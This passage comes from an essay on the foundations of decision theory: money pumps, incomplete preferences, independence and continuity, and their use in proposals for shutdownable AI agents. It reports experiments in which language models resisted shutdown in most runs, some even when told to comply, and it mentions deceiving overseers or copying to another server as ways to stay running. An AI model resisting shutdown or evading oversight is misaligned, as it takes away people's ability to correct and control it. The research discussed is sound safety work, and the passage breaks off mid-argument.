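Even a flawless money-pump argument would show only that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that AI systems will lack them. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which cyclic preferences lead to exploitation, and he stresses that it need not be likely. A prediction that AI systems will lack cyclic preferences does depend on how likely such situations are. For it to hold, someone must have a reason to remove the cycle and a way to do so.

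*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen: an agent may revise its own preferences, its developers may correct them, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. Some utility function fits these purchases, but if the assistant internally prefers saving money and getting better access, it has a reason to change, and its developers have a reason to correct it.

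Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. She notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but that engineers can change a machine much faster than evolution changes a species. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* worried that people slide from the harmless claim that an agent's behaviour fits some utility function to the alarming claim that the agent pursues a goal internally.

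The pressure should depend on how often the costly situations arise. An AI agent that trades all day with parties who can probe its preferences would lose money through a cycle among goods it often buys and sells, and its developers would notice. A cycle among options it rarely meets might never cost it anything. Training could also remove the loss without removing the cycle. If developers reward an agent for the outcome of a whole series of offers, it may learn to decline all three of the dealer's offers and still choose Amsterdam over Cardiff when it faces that choice alone. Such an agent would keep its ten euros, though Gustafsson would still consider it irrational.

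## Must every pair of options be comparable?

Gustafsson's arguments for continuity and for the full versions of transitivity and independence all assume that preferences are complete. So his case for expected utility depends on completeness, which Robert Aumann thought was perhaps the most questionable axiom. Completeness also matters for AI safety, because one proposal for stopping AI agents from resisting shutdown is to give them incomplete preferences.

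### The small-improvement test

A small improvement to one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Suppose a traveller has no preference between Bangkok and Lisbon. If she prefers Lisbon with a €10 voucher to Lisbon without it, but still has no preference between Lisbon with the voucher and Bangkok, she has a gap. If she were indifferent between Bangkok and Lisbon without the voucher, transitivity would require her to prefer Lisbon with the voucher to Bangkok.

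In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses this test to define the distinction between indifference and a gap. If any worsening of either option would make a person prefer the other, he counts the person as indifferent, because the distinction would otherwise have no practical effect. He also separates gaps from comparisons that a person hasn't yet made. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Completeness therefore requires only that the traveller would rank any two cities, or find them tied, if she compared them.

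### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function has no way to describe a gap, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. A set of functions can do it. Suppose the traveller values a holiday both as a rest and as an adventure, and has no settled view of how to weigh the two:

| Holiday | As a rest | As an adventure |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 10 | 10 |
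| Bangkok | 6 | 8 |
| Lisbon | 7 | 4 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 |

She weakly prefers one lottery to another only if its expected utility is at least as high on both functions. For a set U of utility functions, the general rule is

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ \geq\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

The two functions agree on five of the six pairs of cities, because both rank Cardiff first and Amsterdam last. They disagree about Bangkok and Lisbon, which leaves that pair unranked. A voucher that adds 0.1 to both of Lisbon's scores doesn't change this, because Lisbon scores four points below Bangkok as an adventure.

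In the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction, one exact chance of Cardiff was as good as Bangkok for certain. Here, a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise scores 10p on both functions. The traveller prefers the lottery to Bangkok when p is at least 0.8, and prefers Bangkok when p is at most 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8 she has a gap, so Bangkok's value is a range instead of the single number it would be if her preferences were complete.

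Aumann's 1962 theory used a single function that respects every strict preference but doesn't show which options are incomparable. For example, adding up the two columns gives Bangkok 14 and Lisbon 11, as if she preferred Bangkok. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can describe preferences over lotteries if and only if every option is at least as preferred as itself and the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and the version of continuity that concerns limits. Adding the Archimedean version of continuity would make the preferences complete for anyone who strictly prefers at least one option to another.

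### A money pump that permits a loss

Now suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Bangkok. A dealer offers her a ticket to Lisbon for it and, if she accepts, offers to give Bangkok back in exchange for Lisbon and €10. The fee lowers Bangkok's value by 0.1 on each function, so she has a gap between Lisbon and Bangkok with or without the fee. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has paid €10 for a ticket she already had.

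Her preferences don't require her to accept either offer, though. Gustafsson points out that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone, because she may well keep Lisbon after the first swap, and then the dealer has only exchanged one ticket for another.

He also argues that a rational traveller would decline the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, since she would knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must therefore be irrational. The second isn't, because by then the free Bangkok ticket is gone and she has no preference between the options that remain. So the first choice is irrational, even if she goes on to keep Lisbon, because its rationality can't depend on what she does afterwards. The resulting rule of *precaution* forbids giving up an option for a later choice that could leave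 you with a worse version of it and couldn't leave you with anything you prefer to it.

### The Precaution Money Pump

A traveller who follows this rule is safe from the simple pump, but the dealer can turn the rule against her. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, he announces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. She again starts with Bangkok and reasons backwards from the last offer:

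| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap Bangkok for Lisbon and pay €10 | Lisbon minus €10 | Bangkok | Either |
| Third: swap Bangkok for Lisbon | Lisbon | Bangkok or Lisbon minus €10 | Accept |
| Second: pay €20 to keep Bangkok | Bangkok minus €20 | Lisbon | Either |
| First: pay €10 to keep Bangkok | Bangkok minus €10 | Bangkok minus €20 or Lisbon | Accept |

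At the third offer, declining might leave her with Lisbon minus €10 and can't get her anything she prefers to Lisbon, so precaution requires her to take Lisbon. At the first offer, declining might cost her €20 and can't get her anything she prefers to Bangkok minus €10. She therefore pays €10, although she could have kept Bangkok for free by declining all four offers.

Besides the general assumptions of money pumps, this argument assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it must also remain when the other is made worse by some amount. The traveller's gap is symmetrical because her two functions still disagree when a small enough fee is added to either city.

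The argument for precaution is easier to dispute. If she knows that she always keeps what she has unless a swap is an improvement, she can be certain that she would decline the second and fourth offers. But Gustafsson's derivation does not depend on what she expects to do, so it still requires her to pay €10 to guard against choices she is sure she won't make. He replies that the case seems puzzling because we assume that breaking her habit would be irrational. That assumption conflicts with separability, the premise that only the remaining options matter at each choice.

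### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley answers these pumps with a policy of never choosing an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. A traveller who follows it will not pay €20 after refusing to pay €10, and will not take Lisbon minus €10 after refusing Lisbon. If she declines the first offer, she can then end up only with Lisbon or Bangkok without a fee. She does not prefer Bangkok minus €10 to either of these, so her preferences do not require her to pay.

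Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and plans ahead. Suppose she turns down X in order to choose between Y and Z later. Because she plans ahead, she does this only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The policy could force her to act against a strict preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so she wouldn't have turned down X.

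Thornley, posting on LessWrong as EJT, contrasts this with the traveller with cyclic preferences, who can stick to her plan only by choosing against those preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences only has to use its past plan as a tiebreaker between options it doesn't rank.

Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies to tiebreakers too. Suppose the traveller planned to keep Bangkok and has reached the fourth offer. The only reason not to plan on Lisbon minus €10 was that she could have had Lisbon without the fee. She no longer has that chance, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in her taking Lisbon minus €10.

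This is plausible, but keeping Bangkok serves her preferences no worse, so she gives up nothing by following the policy. Gustafsson must also claim that even someone certain to follow the policy must pay to insure herself against breaking it. That claim may persuade people who already accept separability. It gives us little reason to expect AI systems to have complete preferences, since a developer could train an agent to follow the policy, and the agent would then keep its money.

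### Committees that complete their preferences

In the post *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth proposed modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over any swap. The model is again a set of utility functions, with the added rule that the agent keeps what it has when they disagree. Wentworth thought such a system could avoid exploitation without having a single utility function, and gave financial markets as an example.

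He and David Lorell withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If nobody offers them any other swap, they are stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance under which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose they expect 20 chances a year to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto for certain, and they toss a coin to decide whether David gives up his. On average, they then swap 20 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni, so they end up with 20 more pepperoni pizzas and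 20 fewer mushroom.

If both members give up their vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like these have an incentive to complete their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points, such as the assumptions that the members expect the same offers and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

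Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the veto rule causes the problem, not the gaps. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It chooses freely among the rest. If it knows that it will be offered pepperoni later, it will accept anchovy as a step towards it. Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which offers are coming, and Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later swap to pepperoni, accepting anchovy has an expected utility of 2.5 for David and 2 for John, compared with 1 and 2 for mushroom, so the agent accepts. If the chance is 30%, the figures for anchovy are 2.7 and 1.6, so neither choice is dominated and the agent has a gap.

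That answers the question for a single decision, but less fully for an agent that picks one policy for a range of possible offers. If no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates the one it picks, that policy is best for some fixed weighting of the agent's utility functions, by the same geometric argument as in the complete class theorem. The agent's choices in that setting would therefore fit a single utility function. Its preferences would still have gaps, because it could just as well have picked a policy that is best for another weighting.

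Thornley concedes a different weakness: an agent may not mind losing its gaps, which is a serious limitation, in Thornley's view, for anyone who wants to rely on them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would make it prefer Y, because it would then make choices it now dislikes. But if it has a gap between X and Y, acquiring a preference for X would lead only to choices it already finds acceptable.

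### Gaps as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown

Thornley wants to rely on gaps in preference because complete preferences can give an agent a reason to prevent its shutdown or bring it about. A *trajectory* is the whole course of an agent's operation, up to its shutdown. A useful agent must prefer some long trajectories to others. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between an early shutdown and each of two long trajectories when it prefers one of them to the other. It must therefore prefer one option in at least one of these comparisons, which gives it a reason to prevent or cause shutdown. An agent with gaps between early shutdown and both long trajectories has neither reason.

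In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences. They would prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, which makes them useful, but would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. He argues that under some further conditions, such agents will be *neutral*, meaning they will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. A neutral agent wouldn't go to the trouble of deceiving its overseers or copying itself to another server to stay in operation. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a choice rule meant to keep agents with incomplete preferences from accepting sure losses or missing sure gains.

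The pizza argument suggests how neutrality could fail when an agent plans for many situations at once. The agent could delay shutdown where stopping early would go badly, and hasten it where stopping late would. If these changes balance out, each trajectory length is as likely as before, but the agent gets better short and long trajectories.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested the idea on simple agents that move around a grid and collect coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and reach a coin worth 4. It plays the same grid 32 times and can't remember earlier rounds.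 In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the highest total value it could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent pressed the button in the first two rounds, pressing it in the third multiplies the reward by 0.9, and not pressing it multiplies the reward by about 1.11. Since the agent doesn't know what it did before, its best policy is to press the button with probability 0.5 and collect the most valuable coin it can reach in either case.

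Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which an indifferent agent might also do. Dividing by m directs the training towards a gap rather than indifference. The coin worth 4 on a long run then counts for no more than the coin worth 2 on a short one, so the agent should keep choosing at random even if one of the coins becomes more valuable.

On grids outside their training set, the neural network agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the more neutral agents from overfitting to the training grids.

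A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models chose between good and bad versions of a short and a long trajectory, described in a prompt. Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 99.5% before training and 48.7% afterwards. After training, it also almost never chose a bad version.

A harder test used 500 prompts of a kind the models had not trained on. In these, the models could make a later shutdown more likely only by accepting a lower score at every length. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice, but only partly, because a neutral agent would never accept that trade. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length,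 which neutrality does not require.

### Is neutrality worth its price?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that neutral agents give up too much value. In the example with two coins, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 4. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues measure it relative to what is available at the chosen length. If the far coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would still settle for the coin worth 2 half the time. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off not having paid. That reasoning ignores how paying affects your chance of going to jail, just as a neutral agent ignores its own effect on how long it runs.

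Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect neutral agents in the wider world to act like expected utility maximisers who are certain they can't affect when they are shut down. If so, neutral agents would be less useful mainly on tasks where they should protect their own operation.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem calls for a solution with such large drawbacks. Thornley's theorem implies that an agent that expects to do better by running longer will try to prevent its shutdown. But a request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that cares about the consequences, or about people's wishes, may prefer to comply. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told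 them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Thorstad's reply works only for agents that care about such things, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose training failed to make them care. How much usefulness to give up for neutrality therefore depends on how often training fails this way.

### Telling gaps from ties and coin flips

When annotators have to pick a winner, an even split between two responses is ambiguous. The annotators may be indifferent, unable to compare the two, or picking without reading. Or half of them may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Asking each person again helps to identify firm disagreement, because people with firm preferences tend to repeat their picks.

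To separate the other cases, a developer can use the small-improvement test. Take two responses, A and B, and make a copy of A with one error corrected, called A+. Three comparisons are then enough, at least in principle:

| Annotators | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | Even split | Mostly A+ | Mostly A+ |
| Preferential gap between A and B | Even split | Even split | Mostly A+ |
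| Picking at random | Even split | Even split | Even split |

No assignment of one score to each option fits the second row. If A and B have the same score, and annotators pick A+ over A 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will also pick A+ over B 95% of the time.

Real annotators can easily notice the corrected error when A+ appears next to A, but they may overlook it when A+ appears next to a very different response. An indifferent annotator could then seem to have a gap. Pointing out the correction or allowing more time should reduce such oversights without closing a real gap.

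How people behave when they find a choice hard may also reveal gaps in their preferences. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people put off decisions, stick with what they have, and favour an option once a clearly worse version of it is added. A developer could test for all three by giving annotators a "cannot compare" button, preselecting one response to see how often they change it, and adding a worse copy of A to see whether more of them then pick A over B. A careless annotator might also leave the preselected response in place, so the developer would still need the comparison between A+ and A to check that she was paying attention.

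## Must preferences over gambles satisfy independence and continuity?

Someone who ranks every pair of lotteries, and does so transitively, maximises expected utility only if her preferences also satisfy continuity and independence. Independence requires that the ranking of two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. This axiom has been disputed since the early 1950s, when the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many sensible people violate it.

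### Allais's lotteries and Ellsberg's urn

Suppose that someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and that four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out, no assignment of utilities to the amounts fits both preferences. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B requires

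$$u_1 > 0.89u_1 + 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11u_1 > 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0$$

Preferring D to C requires

$$0.10u_5 + 0.90u_0 > 0.11u_1 + 0.89u_0, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.10u_5 + 0.01u_0 > 0.11u_1$$

These contradict each other. Expected utility can account for caution alone. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, and a utility function that rises less with each extra dollar can describe them. Such a function may favour A over B, but if it does, it also favours C over D.

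In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected utility, their first preference means they consider red likelier than black. Adding the probability of yellow to both sides makes "red or yellow" likelier than "black or yellow", so they should prefer to bet on "red or yellow". Changing the utilities doesn't remove the conflict, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs. This preference for bets with known chances, called *ambiguity aversion*, violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

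### Recent experiments

Experimenters often test independence with a simpler pair of choices. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning multiplied by 2/3. Economists call this reversal the *common ratio effect*.

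Random error can produce the same pattern in people whose preferences satisfy independence. Suppose someone's expected utilities favour the sure payment, and she picks it 80% of the time. Scaling down the chances of winning shrinks the difference in expected utility, so errors reverse her choice more often, and she may pick the safer lottery only 60% of the time. She will then switch from safe to risky in 32% of cases and from risky to safe in 12%.

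Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts an effect only if the majority choice reverses, because errors of this kind can bring a majority closer to half but not past it. On this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show the opposite. In a newer data set that covers a wider range of amounts and probabilities, both figures are 10%. So the effect seems to be real, but researchers have mostly looked for it where it is strongest.

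Independence is also not the axiom that people violate most. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the axioms of expected utility together. Each of the 168 subjects divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in one of three equally likely states, and the prices changed every round. For each subject, Dembo and colleagues calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted a given theory. If we allow up to 5% shrinkage, the choices of 63.1% of subjects fit some utility function over the payoffs. Only 28.0% fit one that never ranks a lottery above another with better chances of large payoffs, and 16.1% fit expected utility.

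For 85.1% of subjects, the violations of these more basic requirements were larger than the further violation of independence. A theory that gives up only independence therefore can't explain most of what these people did. However, the design may understate Allais's effect because it has no counterpart to the 1% chance of ending up with nothing.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 154 subjects who knew the probability of only one of the three states. Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as choices with known probabilities did. But with a tolerance of 10%, expected utility fitted 28.6% of subjects, while the broadest class of theories that allow for ambiguity fitted 68.2%. On average, the subjects were only mildly averse to ambiguity.

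### The case for independence

Goods in a bundle can affect one another's value because their owner gets all of them. A left shoe, for example, is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But the owner of a lottery ticket gets only one of its prizes. If the draw produces ticket 50, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If it produces one of tickets 1 to 11, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. There seems to be no reason for the prize for ticket 50 to affect what someone wants to win with ticket 1.

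Violating independence can also cost money. Suppose a player prefers D to C, but would take $1 million for certain over a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She holds D, and a dealer tells her in advance about two offers:

```
FIRST OFFER: pay $10 to be left alone?
│
├── pay ───── D, minus $10
│
└── refuse ── the draw
              │
              ├── tickets 12–100 (89%) ── nothing
              │
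              └── tickets 1–11 (11%)
                  │
                  SECOND OFFER: swap your chance for $1 million?
                  │
                  ├── swap ──── $1 million for certain
                  │
                  └── refuse ── 10/11 chance of $5 million
```

She would swap at the second offer, so refusing to pay would give her lottery C, an 11% chance of $1 million. She prefers D to C by more than ten dollars, so she pays. But she could have kept D for free by refusing both offers, and she would then have ten dollars more whichever ticket comes up.

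The tree is an instance of Gustafsson's money pump for independence. He also describes a longer money pump that works on anyone with Allais's or Ellsberg's preferences, whatever she thinks of the sure million on its own. Both arguments require separability, the premise that only the options still available matter at each choice, but not completeness or transitivity.

### Theories that weaken independence

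The economist John Quiggin proposed *rank-dependent utility* in 1982. It orders a lottery's outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and values the lottery at

$$V(L) = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} w\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,[\,u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\,]$$

The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function w of the chance of getting at least that much. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might have w(p) = p². With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, the lotteries are worth:

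| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's subjects do. For her, a gamble's value falls by 0.0199 when the chance of at least a million drops from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when that chance drops from 11% to 10%.

Quiggin's theory is usually taken to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the same formula as an account of rational choice, which she calls *risk-weighted expected utility*. She takes w to express how much weight an agent gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Expected utility doesn't let the agent choose this weight. Buchak's theory keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it never ranks a lottery above one with better chances throughout. It keeps independence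 only for lotteries that rank the states in the same order.

Gilboa (1985), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, brought this idea into Savage's framework, where probabilities are not given. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might give heads and tails a weight of 0.4 each, which sums to 0.8 even though one of them is sure to come up. The sure-thing principle then holds only among acts that rank the states the same way.

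Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, instead gave the agent a whole set of probabilities, C. She values an act f at its worst expected utility over that set:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \ \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1, betting on red is worth 1/3 and betting on black is worth 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. These values match Ellsberg's pattern. The rule gives every act a number, so it leaves no preferential gaps. An agent who preferred one act to another only when its expected utility was higher under every probability in the set would have many.

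Bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 under this rule. But if a coin toss decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The mixture is better than either bet because the uncertainties cancel out, which violates independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the option mixed into both alternatives has the same value in every state, since such an option can't offset any uncertainty.

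Scott Garrabrant, who studies the foundations of rational agency, rejects independence out of a concern for fairness. He describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. The utilities below are invented for illustration:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Under Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, the couple score each option by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, which is the square root of the product. Boston scores 0.42 and Atlanta 0.30, so they would choose Boston over Atlanta. But a coin toss between the two cities gives Alice an expected utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.35, so it scores 0.46. They prefer the lottery to each of its outcomes because it gives both of them a reasonable chance.

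Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, where they will move if he gets it. The plan scores 0.59 overall if they would otherwise move to Atlanta, and 0.53 if they would otherwise move to Boston. They now favour Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already benefits so much from the plan. Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat her own conflicting values this way. The rule still gives a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries.

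### Fixing a policy in advance

In Garrabrant's example, Bob doesn't get the job, and a dealer offers to move the couple to Boston instead of Atlanta for one cent. They would pay if they considered only the two remaining cities, but they refuse because they are still judging the whole plan, including the chance they had of moving to California. Such agents are called *updateless* because they act on the policy that looked best before they learned how things turned out.

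The player with lottery D can escape in the same way. She has three policies to choose from at the start. Paying gives her D minus $10, refusing and then swapping gives her C, and refusing both offers gives her D for free. She prefers the last of these. If she sticks to it, the dealer gets nothing from her, although she may have to turn down a sure million.

Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that carrying out its plans is enough to protect an agent from exploitation, so it can drop the second condition and safely violate independence. The post quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the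 possibilities it has ruled out.

In a reply, Elliott Thornley recalled Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, that the player must either act against her preferences at the second offer or have changed them. The post's author answered that the agent's preferences are about the whole course of events and stay the same throughout. That answer is consistent, but it lets a draw that is already over affect what the player chooses. A second player with the same preferences, who arrives after the draw and receives a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million as a gift, would swap it for the million. The two players have identical options and identical futures, yet they choose differently. Someone who accepts this difference can resist the money pump, but finding it absurd is a reason to accept separability, and with it the pump.

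An agent can fix a policy in advance without violating independence. If it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, its preferences over policies satisfy the axiom. Agents that fix a policy and do violate independence show that the violation need not leave them worse off, but not that it benefits them.

The post's positive case for dropping independence met stronger objections:

- It defends Allais's preferences by arguing that someone with a large safety net can afford more risk. A commenter pointed out that this gets the pattern backwards. When tickets 12 to 100 pay a million, people choose the *safer* lottery.
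- It relies on *ergodicity economics*, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this agent chooses exactly like an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The author replied that the two differ when gains and losses are fixed sums. Another commenter thought the theory violates completeness, because it has no common measure for the two kinds of gamble.
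- Thornley argued that getting nothing after giving up a sure million is more disappointing than just getting nothing. If these are different outcomes, preferring A and D doesn't violate independence at all. The author objected that this makes the axiom impossible to violate.

Another reader suggested testing the disappointment explanation by having the prize go to a charity without telling the chooser the result. One commenter would still have picked A and D because the money would matter so much to a poorly funded charity. But placing a high value on the first million should also make C more attractive, so that reason doesn't explain the reversal. Gustafsson's rule, that two outcomes differ only if it can be rational to care about the difference, keeps the axiom from becoming empty. It also means people who disagree about whether disappointment matters will disagree about who has violated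 the axiom.

### When both outcomes are real

The comparison with shoes relied on the fact that only one prize of a lottery becomes real. In 2009, Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, noticed that this is not true of *indexical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about where or who you are in the world. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

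Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and you don't know which. You and your copy think alike, so you will press the same button. Pressing A or B protects both of you or neither, while pressing C protects exactly one of you. If you don't know whether you are the original, C looks like an even lottery between A and B, yet it is better than either.

The example shows that independence is wrong for probabilities of being at one place or another within a single world. It does not count against the axiom for probabilities of whole worlds, because the outcome is then "one of us is protected", which is certain. In a reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai wrote that Vladimir Nesov had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and that this discussion informed the first write-up of updateless decision theory two months later.

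### Continuity and strict priorities

Continuity fails when an agent gives one concern absolute priority over another. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept even a tiny risk of sudden death to get the second one.

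Of his four arguments, the one against such preferences is the only one he considers "almost" a money pump. Suppose the traveller who puts avoiding Amsterdam above everything else has a ticket to Cardiff with a one-in-a-million chance of sending her to Amsterdam instead. She would pay a dealer €10 to remove that chance, and she would pay the same however small the chance was. The dealer therefore gets a fixed fee for a change that will almost certainly make no difference.

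Unlike the traveller with cyclic preferences, she pays for a reduction in the risk she cares about most. To call her irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit, and he concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle against paying for nothing. If she says that Amsterdam is infinitely bad, he replies that she should then pay any finite sum to avoid the tiniest risk of it, which he finds fanatical. But giving something absolute priority means being willing to pay that much, so his reply won't persuade someone who accepts such priorities.

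A more practical objection is that absolute priorities make other preferences almost irrelevant. Almost everything a person does slightly changes her chance of dying. If safety always came first, her other preferences would affect her choice only when two options were exactly equally safe, which hardly ever happens.

### Strict priorities for AI systems

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want to use absolute priorities to make AI systems obey shutdown instructions. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others. They begin with an ordinary utility function that adds the value of the task and a bonus for following the human's shutdown instructions. The policy complies as long as the bonus exceeds anything it could gain by disobeying.

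If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 15 is enough to stop the policy from evading shutdown to finish one task. It is not enough if evading shutdown would let it finish three. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make the policy useless, because infinity plus 2 is no less than infinity plus 9. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a pair of numbers:

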